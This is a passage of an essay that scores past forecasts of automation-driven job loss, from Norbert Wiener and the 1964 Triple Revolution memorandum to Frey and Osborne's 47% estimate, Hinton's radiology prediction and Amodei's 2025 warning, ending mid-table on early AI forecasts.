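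In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener gave the same interval of ten to twenty years, this time for the new machines "to come into their own", barring political upheaval or another great war. Language Log quotes this passage and his caveat that such dates were an economic matter on which he was no expert. He was less cautious about the consequences, and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (quoted in The American Interest).

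The Korean War began in June 1950. Wiener may have had a larger mobilization in mind, but American unemployment fell to 2.9% in 1953. The longer period he gave ended around 1969, when unemployment was 3.5%. He was wrong about how the machines would affect jobs, but he did better on their adoption, since American businesses were using about 20,000 computers by 1965.

### A slump and a new machine

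After the Korean War, unemployment crept upwards, and it was higher at each peak of the business cycle than at the one before. Then a ten-month recession began in April 1960. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Computers were spreading through offices and factories in the same years, and many people blamed them for the rise in unemployment.

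In February 1961, with 5.4 million Americans out of work, Time magazine ran an article called "The Automation Jobless". It reported that many labour experts blamed automation for much of the unemployment, and that the new industries offered few jobs to the unskilled. But it also said that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the general drop in business.

The drop in business had an obvious cause. The economist Bill Mitchell points out in *Automation and full employment* that the central bank raised interest rates in 1959 and that the federal budget went from a deficit of 2.6% of national output that year to a small surplus in 1960. Losing so much demand in a year would have led to job losses even without computers.

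People also quoted figures for job losses with little evidence. TIME's *Come the Revolution* had reported an estimate that intelligent machines would replace 7.5 million workers in ten years. In the early 1960s John Snyder, whose company U.S. Industries sold a $2,500 factory robot, was widely quoted as saying that automation replaced 40,000 workers a week. Robinson (1965), in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, found that Snyder had no meaningful statistics to support this. Forty thousand a week is about 2 million a year, and an average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964. If the displaced workers had stayed jobless, unemployment would have doubled in about two years.

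Robinson shows how such a large figure could seem plausible. Between 1.5 and 2 million American jobs did disappear each year, but this total included every job lost because a firm went bankrupt or customers switched breakfast cereals. Over the same period, employers created between 2.5 and 3.5 million jobs a year. Labor Department economists estimated that manufacturing lost an average of 187,000 jobs a year during the 1950s. Robinson also recalls forecasts from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10% in 1965, but it was below 5% when that year began.

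The social scientist Donald Michael, who coined the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and automatic machinery, was the most careful of the alarmed writers. In *Cybernation* (1962), he forecast that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as "middle-level people" were expected to, and that machines would be doing most of the routine blue-collar and white-collar tasks "that can be done by cybernation". That last phrase makes the second forecast nearly impossible to disprove, because any task that people still did in 1982 could count as one that machines could not do. His specific examples are easier to check. He saw no reason why a computer able to identify fingerprints should not appear within two decades, and police forces had such systems by then. He also thought that computers could make bank tellers unnecessary, but banks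 still employ them.

Michael listed his assumptions, including that social attitudes would change little and that the weapons industries would keep supporting a major share of the economy. The Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) observed that they all amounted to assuming that the trends of the previous ten years would continue. Others dropped the assumptions and predicted that the changes would come sooner. *Dissent*'s *Cybernation*, a reaction to the pamphlet, said that "very soon" the question would be whether industrial workers would have any hours of work at all.

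### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The best-known statement of the alarm came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose 26 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. On 22 March they sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weaponry, human rights and cybernation. It dealt mostly with cybernation, the use of computers to control automatic machines. The signers argued that such machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. They also argued that factories would lose customers as machines took jobs, because most people could buy goods only if they had work. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

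They gave no date, and wrote that "no responsible observer" would try to describe the exact pace of the change. But in their covering letter they said that radical measures would become unavoidable "in the very near future", and warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the government did not adopt policies like theirs. Several of their statistical claims also implied forecasts, which the table compares with official figures.

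| What the committee claimed or implied | Measure | 1964 | 1969 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand could not rise fast enough for full employment | Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Black unemployment would not fall substantially | Nonwhite unemployment rate | 9.6% | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Private job creation would nearly stop | Private payroll jobs | 48.7 million | 58.2 million | 62.3 million |
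| More and more people would give up on work | Share of adults working or seeking work | 58.7% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| A permanent poor and jobless class was forming | People below the poverty line | 36.1 million | 24.1 million | 25.9 million |

The whole argument depended on productivity growth. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, and the signers expected it to grow faster "from now on". Instead, growth slowed to a little under 3% a year between 1964 and 1969 and to little more than 1% a year between 1973 and 1979.

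The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote that private industry "through its own efforts" had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It said there would be no significant private job creation in the coming years if computers spread to services as many expected. An article in Commentary by Ben Seligman, an economist who signed the committee's memorandum, shows why the number was so small. Government jobs made up 46% of the growth, jobs that depended on government purchases 19%, jobs at non-profit institutions 16%, and part-time private jobs 14%. The remaining 5% is roughly the committee's 200,000.

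By the usual definition, private employers added 9.5 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and governments added 2.6 million. Some of the private jobs were part-time or depended on military orders, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the private total near zero. Manufacturing alone gained almost 3 million jobs.

In one of its harshest claims, the committee called promises of jobs for Black workers "a cruel and dangerous hoax". Official statistics grouped Black workers with other nonwhite workers, and the unemployment rate for that group fell by a third over the next five years. The signers were right about the racial gap, however, because the nonwhite rate was still about twice the white rate in 1969.

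The memorandum was also partly right about people leaving the workforce. The share of men working or looking for work fell from 81% in 1964 to 78% in 1975, but so many women took jobs that the overall share rose. Poverty fell by a third and then stopped falling. Poverty was also less closely tied to joblessness than the memorandum suggests, since about half of poor Americans in 1963 lived in households whose main earner worked full-time.

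Social disorder did come, with riots in Los Angeles in 1965 and in Newark and Detroit in 1967. Joblessness in Black neighbourhoods was one of the grievances, but it was long-standing, and national nonwhite unemployment was falling at the time. The signers therefore deserve some credit for predicting unrest, though little for their explanation of it.

#### Two defences of the memorandum

Unemployment in 1975 was the highest since the Second World War, so the 1975 column is weak evidence for the claims it seems to support. In 1973, before the recession took hold, unemployment was 4.9% and the nonwhite rate about 9%, both lower than in 1964. Using 1975 to defend the memorandum would repeat its error of treating a slump as permanent.

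A more serious defence is that war spending hid the problem. The signers had written that unemployment would be several times higher without the military and space spending that absorbed 10% of national output, and spending on Vietnam then increased the demand for workers. But unemployment had already fallen to about 4% by the end of 1965, before most of the war spending. The military budget later shrank from about 9% of output in 1968 to under 6% in 1973, and unemployment rose by only about a percentage point.

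Nor can the signers say that their warning prevented the harm it predicted, as defenders of the Y2K repairs could, because Congress never guaranteed everyone an income, as they had urged. Congress did cut taxes in early 1964, but Seligman thought this would do as little for the hard-core unemployed as lighting "a match to Antarctica".

### Why the slump looked permanent

In August 1964 Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the question. Its members included Reuther, the civil-rights leader Whitney Young, the economist Robert Solow and, until his death in April 1965, John Snyder. In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission described the view that a glut of productivity was about to make jobs obsolete, and wrote, "We dissent from this view."

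Its explanation rests on simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more per hour, and more people want jobs, the economy has to grow to employ them all. Unemployment rises when

growth in output < growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours worked

The commission expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year over the following decade, the labour force to grow by about 1.9%, and hours worked to fall by 0.3% to 0.4%. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment steady. Technology raises output per hour, so the alarmists were right that it could cause unemployment if demand did not keep up. But unemployment had risen in the 1950s because output growth slowed, from 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 to 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have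 stopped the rise. After 1960 growth averaged more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

That recovery also tested the rival theory of "structural" unemployment. If machines had made less educated workers unemployable, extra demand should have helped graduates and left the others behind. In 1965 the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. The commission compared the labour market to a queue. Employers start with the applicants they find most attractive, at the front, and go further back only when they need more people. In a slump the people at the back look unemployable, though many will get jobs when demand returns.

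The productivity figures were also misleading. Output per hour usually jumps after a recession, because firms give their existing staff more to do before they hire. The memorandum relied on the years 1961 to 1963, which all came just after a recession. Three years were also too few to establish a trend. If productivity growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, which is about right for the period, the average of three unrelated years will typically be off by 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 points. Robinson gives growth of 3.6% a year since 1960 and 3.1% a year between 1947 and 1960. The gap of half a point could easily have been chance.

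Even the longer-term rise in productivity growth since the war came partly from farming. Output per hour in the private economy grew by 2% a year before the war and by about 3.2% afterwards, but without agriculture the later figure was 2.5%. The sociologist Daniel Bell, another member of the commission, explained in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that farm productivity had soared because surplus workers left for better-paid factory jobs.

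Bell also thought that people were arguing from spectacular examples. The Labor Department had studied 36 large industries and expected 16 of them to make no use of computers over the next decade and six more to use them only in their offices. The federal government was among the heaviest users, yet a survey of 1,325,000 of its employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years, and that at most 2% of those displaced had lost their jobs. The government was growing and could move people to other work, which employers in a shrinking industry like coal mining could not have done.

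### Scoring the calm forecast

The National Commission published projections for 1975, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had prepared at its request. These projections should be judged by the same standard as the memorandum.

| Measure for 1975 | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 88.7 million | 85.8 million |
| Unemployment rate | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |
| Government jobs | 14.8 million | 14.7 million |
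| Manufacturing jobs | 19.7 million | 18.3 million |
| Jobs in services such as health and hotels | 12.3 million | 13.9 million |
| White-collar share of employment | 48% | 50% |
| Blue-collar share of employment | 34% | 33% |
| Nonwhite unemployment relative to the overall rate | 2.5 times, if recent trends continued | 1.6 times |

The projections for types of work were very good. Projected total employment was only about 3% too high, partly because the official count later raised its minimum age from 14 to 16. But this accuracy was partly luck. More women looked for work than the Bureau had expected, so the labour force reached nearly 94 million instead of the roughly 91 million the projection implied. The extra workers partly offset a far worse error about unemployment.

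The 3% figure was an assumption, so it is unfair to score it as a prediction. But the commission chose it because it believed that neither the public nor officials would allow another period of slow growth in demand. Bell went further and said that full employment was "no problem", even without war, for a modern government willing to use its fiscal powers. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, and the usual remedy for one made the other worse. The commission had warned that tight labour markets could bring inflation, but it was as confident in economic management as the alarmists were in machines, and it did not foresee a decade in which governments would struggle to control both inflation and unemployment.

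Its record on technology is better. It correctly predicted no sharp break in technical progress by 1975 and no substantial increase in the rate of productivity growth, though it missed the slowdown in that growth after 1973. It also estimated that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to affect the economy much, so any technology that would matter by 1975 was probably already in commercial development. The microprocessor, which put a computer's central circuits on one chip, went on sale in 1971 and had little effect on the economy until well after 1975.

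### Early or wrong

Some later writers, among them the software entrepreneur Martin Ford, think the alarmists were early rather than wrong. The best evidence for this comes from The American Interest, which reports that automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when hardly anyone was still debating it. Pay then rose mostly for workers at the top and bottom, while those in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate, fell behind. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* also credits Wiener with foreseeing that automation would put some factory workers out of work, but finds no comparable rise in overall unemployment.

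This is a fair reason to worry about automation but a poor defence of the warning, because the signers wrote that joblessness and inadequate incomes "confront us now" and denied that they were describing a society three or four generations away. They also predicted that the economy would need ever fewer workers, but unemployment was only about 3.6% in 2019. They were right that some workers would suffer, but wrong about when and how many. Even if computers eventually end most paid work, as later job forecasters have suggested, that will not show that three years of productivity figures from the 1960s were evidence for it.

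The timing mattered because the two diagnoses called for different remedies. A government that believed in a permanent shortage of work would have concentrated on supporting people without jobs, while one that believed in a slump would have tried to create demand first. If Johnson's advisers had accepted that extra demand could no longer create jobs, they might have stopped trying to create them for people who in fact found work within five years.

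The alarm changed policy, but mostly on a small scale. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers, and the Manpower Development and Training Act followed in 1962. Seligman reported that 27,500 unemployed people received training in 1963 and that 17,000 of them used it. The Area Redevelopment Act of 1961, meant to bring employers to depressed towns, had committed more than $200 million by the end of 1963, enough for perhaps 20,000 jobs.

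The commission was the most thoughtful response to the alarm, and its recommendations were bolder than its diagnosis. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, offer 14 years of free public education and guarantee families a minimum income. The Triple Revolution had demanded a similar guarantee, but the commission wanted it for people who could not work or earned too little, regardless of how computers affected the number of jobs. Congress funded some public-service jobs in the 1970s. President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House of Representatives twice but failed in the Senate.

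## The job-loss forecasts of the 2010s and their successors

The best-known warning about jobs in the 2010s was *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning specialist, estimated that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk. Frey and Osborne asked, occupation by occupation, what machines would be able to do, whereas the alarmists of the 1960s had extended a few years of productivity figures into the future.

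The 47% figure is an estimate of exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that a technology could perform, and not a forecast of jobs lost. Exposed jobs may survive because employers find the machines too expensive, customers buy more of a product once it gets cheaper, or workers switch to tasks that the machines cannot do. But journalists, officials and even critics were soon quoting the 47% as a forecast.

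### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

They first labeled 70 occupations by hand, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if they could not. The group chose only occupations it felt sure about. It gave a 1 to 37 of the 70, according to *Behind the headline number* (2019), a critical study by the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland.

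To extend these opinions to other occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine ratings from O*NET, a US Labor Department database of what each occupation demands. The ratings covered three kinds of work that they thought would be hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

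A classifier, a program that learns to sort things from labelled examples, then worked out how the nine ratings went with the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a score f and turns the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 means 70%. The classifier, a Gaussian process, gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. If an occupation resembles none of the 70, its probability moves towards 50%.

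To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. It ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time. This shows only that the classifier could reproduce the group's opinions, and even a higher score would not have shown that the group was right about what computers could do.

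Finally, they applied the classifier to 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs in 2010. Occupations with at least a 70% probability of automation held 47% of the jobs, those between 30% and 70% held 19%, and those below 30% held 33%.

The 47% is therefore the share of jobs above a cutoff, not the share one should expect to be automatable. If every occupation had the lowest probability in its band, the expected share would be 0.47 × 0.7 + 0.19 × 0.3, or about 39%. If every occupation had the highest, it would be 0.47 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 70%. Coelli and Borland found that moving the cutoff also changes the result a great deal. With the cutoff at 70%, their figure is slightly higher than the original because they left out the self-employed.

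| Probability that counts as "high risk" | Share of US jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 64% |
| 60% or more | 60% |
| 70% or more | 48% |
| 80% or more | 43% |
| 90% or more | 31% |
| 95% or more | 17% |

The date was even vaguer. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", or around 2023 to 2033 counting from publication.

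### How an exposure estimate became a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explained that they had left out wages, regulation and public resistance, all of which would affect the outcome. But elsewhere they treated their probabilities as a rough timeline, writing that the occupations with the highest probabilities were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". This confuses how sure someone is that a machine could do a job with how soon it will. They also wrote that truck driving and legal writing would soon be automated.

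Others dropped the remaining qualifications. The paper had more than 6,800 scholarly citations by November 2020, according to *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, a set of slides by Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Handel lists a White House economic report, a federal audit office and the World Bank among those that used its results or method. In 2015 the International Labour Organization applied the approach to five Southeast Asian countries and estimated that 56% of their jobs were at high risk of displacement "over the next decade or two", omitting the paper's "perhaps".

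To the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the paper seemed to predict that the number of American grounds workers would fall from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. That reading confuses a 95% chance that computers could do the job with a loss of 95% of the jobs. To ridicule the estimate, Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing this work.

Other critics made the same change. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster automation, complained in *Unfortunately Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017) that virtually every article on technology and jobs cited the study. Five years later, ITIF's *Oops* described the study as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs over 20 years. Even Handel, in a careful 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, called it a forecast of a 47% decline in total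 jobs. A forecast of mass job loss made a better headline for people who were alarmed and was easier for sceptics to refute.

### Testing the estimate against employment

Coelli and Borland took the disclaimer into account by testing whether the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered most automatable had grown more slowly than the others, rather than whether 47% of jobs had gone. For 701 occupations, they compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with the percentage change in employment between 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations.

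High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% over the five years and the rest by about 10.9%, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.15). The link between risk and growth was clearer across the full range of probabilities. On the fitted line, an occupation with a probability of zero grew by 13% and one with a probability of 100% by a little over 6%. But the probabilities explained only about 2% of the variation in growth.

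Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs computers would affect: asking whether the work was routine. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, while other kinds of work grew by 11% to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether work was routine, most of the link between job growth and Frey and Osborne's probabilities disappeared. The classifier had correctly detected the weakness of clerical employment, but the simpler test already showed it.

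Coelli and Borland mainly blame the hand labels. The group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although they interpret records, interview staff and design the systems that automate reporting. The group had also assumed that the necessary data would be available, although gathering information is a large part of many office jobs. The classifier gave higher probabilities to jobs that demand more manual dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne had listed dexterity as an obstacle to automation. It put personal care aides at high risk, but their number nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018, to more than 2 million.

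#### The estimates near 10%

Another group of economists objected that people with the same job title do different things. In a 2016 OECD working paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then recalculated the risk for each worker. In a 2017 follow-up, they estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Handel counts three studies that changed Frey and Osborne's assumptions and arrived at about 10%.

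Coelli and Borland doubt that the lower figure corrects the higher one, though people often cite it that way. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupation groups. Averaging a very automatable job with a safe one produces a middling probability, so few workers end up above 70%. The gap between 47% and 9% may therefore come mostly from coarse data. Both numbers also estimate exposure to automation without setting a date for job losses, so neither can be tested against one.

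Frey and Osborne later used the example of lamplighters to explain why they distrusted calculations based on tasks. Cities installed electric lights, which engineers eventually controlled from substations, so the job disappeared without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Someone assessing the job task by task would have declared it safe. This is a strong argument against low estimates, but it also makes exposure harder to measure by any method, including theirs.

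#### Two checks by sceptics

Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, did a rougher check in *Oops* in 2022. The American economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013, and unemployment was 3.7%. Employment of insurance underwriters, which he identified as the occupation at highest risk, had grown by 16.4% by the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the occupation at lowest risk, had shrunk by 8.9%. Across all occupations, he found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and worse job growth, so the risk scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in job growth. His two examples prove little, because exceptions are easy to find among 700 occupations. The total of 16 million cannot test an exposure estimate either, but it does refute the reading of the 47% as a forecast of rapid mass unemployment.

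In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs in danger. He compared their employment with the Bureau's ten-year projections, which assume that technology changes jobs gradually. Employment in the group grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, almost exactly the 7.8% that the Bureau had projected. Individual occupations differed much more from their projections.

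| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +10% | +7% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +14% | +30% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Cashiers | +4% | +3% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

The last three rows are late warnings, because the Bureau badly underestimated how fast these jobs would disappear. They also suggest why it is risky to attribute every decline to AI. The Bureau's researchers attribute the fall in telemarketing mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and the fall in programming mostly to companies moving work abroad. Frey and Osborne were right that telemarketing jobs were at risk, but the jobs declined largely for a reason unrelated to their model.

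Handel also worked out how unusual a 47% loss of jobs over 20 years would be. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter each decade loses 44% of its jobs in two decades. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. For the economy to lose 47% of its jobs, total employment would have to shrink about that fast. In his slides, Handel expected the share of employment in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group to fall by 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030. But all of this evidence stops in 2019, before language models could do much office work.

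### The authors' second look, and the record to 2026

In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk. They revisited their estimate ten years later, a year after the release of ChatGPT, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2023), and acknowledged that algorithms could now do jobs well beyond what they had described. They had thought that social skills would protect workers, but now suggested that if people could do a task remotely, AI could do it too. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to vanish.

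Frey and Osborne were less alarmed than their reputation suggested. They compared language models to satellite navigation, which let ordinary drivers compete with experienced taxi drivers. When Uber arrived in a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%, but driving jobs did not disappear. Frey said that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology" because it still needed a person to work with it (Meyer, 2023, *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*). The pair declined to publish a new headline figure.

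They also predicted that larger versions of existing models would add little to what computers could automate, and that language models might already be close to their upper limit. The models improved enormously over the next three years, so two people famous for an alarming number had this time underestimated how soon capabilities would improve. However, Frey's statement in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* holds only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and nobody has defined which later advances count as breakthroughs, so it is hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

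Employment has held up better than the pessimistic forecasts of 2013 or recent progress in AI might suggest. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, and the unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). But hiring has been weak. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month and grew by an average of only 71,000 a month over the year. Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures, according to PBS News's *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

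Hiring can be weak even if machines are not replacing people. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. But the low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

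### Radiologists, truck drivers and burger cooks

Some forecasts covered a single occupation, which makes them easier to score. Late in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then said it might take ten. Around the same time, a paper in a leading radiology journal suggested that radiology might no longer exist as a specialty in a few years.

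The number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association figures in Handel's article. Their share of all physicians who mainly treat patients fell from 4.35% to 4.26%. Demand had not collapsed by 2025, when American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to the magazine Works in Progress. The later of Hinton's two dates passed in late 2026.

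Hinton was partly right about what AI could do. By 2022, many research papers had found that AI matched or beat radiologists at interpreting particular kinds of image. But radiologists also choose which scans to do, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and doctors can end up ordering more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. As a claim about the whole job, his five-year forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86 if "completely obvious" means "almost certain", which Sherman Kent's table put at 93%.

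Following his advice to stop training radiologists would have done more damage than the forecast itself. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that stopped training them in 2016 would have had no new ones from 2021, a loss of roughly a thousand a year while demand was still growing.

Truck driving was the most popular example. Frey and Osborne's "soon" has no deadline, but in 2017 the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, warned that driverless trucks could cut the demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030. The number of heavy truck drivers in the United States rose from 1.8 million in 2008 to 2.0 million in 2019, and to about 2.2 million in 2024. Demand may still fall, since the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025. But even a 50% fall by 2030 would mean American companies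 cutting about 1.1 million drivers in a few years, which looks very unlikely.

Writers also exaggerated how many jobs were at stake. Some counted 3 million truck drivers, including people who make local deliveries. Handel puts the number of heavy-truck drivers at 1.7 million, and some of those drove cement mixers or other vehicles that seldom make the long motorway trips suited to driverless trucks.

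In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year. This led some people to forecast, similarly, that fast-food employment could fall by 25% to 50% by about 2030. Instead it grew from 3.2 million in 2008 to 4.0 million in 2019. The forecast period has not ended, but the machine has existed for most of it without having the predicted effect.

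### The 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, two months after his forecast about AI-written code, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the danger. Unlike Frey and Osborne, he was plainly talking about job losses, but he said only that they "could" happen and gave no probability.

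Only the warning's unemployment prediction is easy to check, because the government publishes the rate every month. There is no official category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so people could argue for years about whether half of them had gone. The warning's range of dates runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The first date has passed with unemployment far below 10%, and the last is three and a half years away.

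For unemployment to reach 10% by then, about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed in a labour force of roughly 170 million, or about 240,000 more a month from November 2026. That would be a disaster, but the pace is possible. American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in 22 months during the financial crisis.

#### Evidence that young workers are losing out

The strongest early support came from a Stanford University study of payroll records covering millions of American workers, published in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment by age after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software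 developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak.

The pattern fits Amodei's account, in which AI first replaces beginners, who mostly do simple, well-defined tasks. But interest rates rose over the same period, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists tried to remove such influences by comparing workers within the same firm. This accounts for firms that cut staff across the board, but not for firms that keep experienced people and stop hiring beginners for ordinary financial reasons. The decline is also much smaller than half.

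Recent graduates often blame AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications, had about 19 interviews and received no offers. Unemployment is higher among recent graduates than among workers as a whole, according to the New York Fed, part of the US central bank. But this gap existed before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause.

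#### Evidence against

In 2026 Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the year's graduates might face the highest graduate unemployment in years, even without a recession. This warning was much narrower than Amodei's, and economists could check it within months. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when graduate unemployment is usually highest. They compared recent graduates with recent graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

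Fink's fear did not come true in summer 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to either comparison group. When Fairlie and Wu also counted people who had stopped searching but said they wanted a job, the graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence against a slow decline. The survey reaches about 60,000 households a month, few of which include a recent graduate, so it could miss a modest rise. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. Frey and Osborne suggested in 2023 that AI would affect those jobs first, but the higher unemployment could also be due to employers moving remote work abroad or losing interest in it.

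TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) notes that Fairlie and Wu's findings differ from Stanford's 2025 findings. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Suppose a graduate who would once have become a programmer takes a job managing a shop. Employment in an exposed occupation falls by one, but unemployment does not change. If many graduates did this, AI would be hurting their careers and pay without causing the unemployment that Amodei described.

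Some simplifying assumptions make it possible to estimate how much the calm so far should count against the warning. Suppose an observer in May 2025 was 50% sure that unemployment would reach 10% within Amodei's range of May 2026 to May 2030, with every month equally likely, and otherwise expected it to stay below 10%. By November 2026 only 6 of the 48 months had passed, so the observer's probability should have fallen only to 47%. If unemployment is still below 10% at the end of 2028, the probability should fall to about 26%. An observer who expects AI to displace workers gradually should lower the probability faster, because unemployment would have to start rising well before it reached 10%.

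## Expert predictions of human-level AI

People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have nothing like the monthly employment figures that forecasters of job losses can check themselves against, and most of them rely on judgement. An expert considers what machines can do now, thinks about the problems that remain and guesses how long it will take to solve them. Some experts also calculate, for example, the year when computers will match the processing power of the brain, but they still have to judge whether processing power is what matters.

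Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, give reasons to expect these guesses to be poor. People learn to predict well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while a researcher who predicts human-level AI in 20 years finds out perhaps once in a career, about a machine unlike any they had seen.

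How well people can predict a date also depends on whether the remaining work needs effort or new ideas. Project managers can often estimate effort quite well, even for creative products such as video games. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will solve a famous problem, because nobody can predict when the necessary insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters who extrapolate computing power often gave no argument for their assumption that effort will be enough.

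### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. They and a colleague had built a program that proved mathematical theorems. The journal Operations Research published the talk in 1958, and Conversable Economist quotes its four predictions for the following ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | Arrival |
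|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Between 1996 and 2026, depending on what counts as important |
| A computer writes music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Arguably the 1990s |
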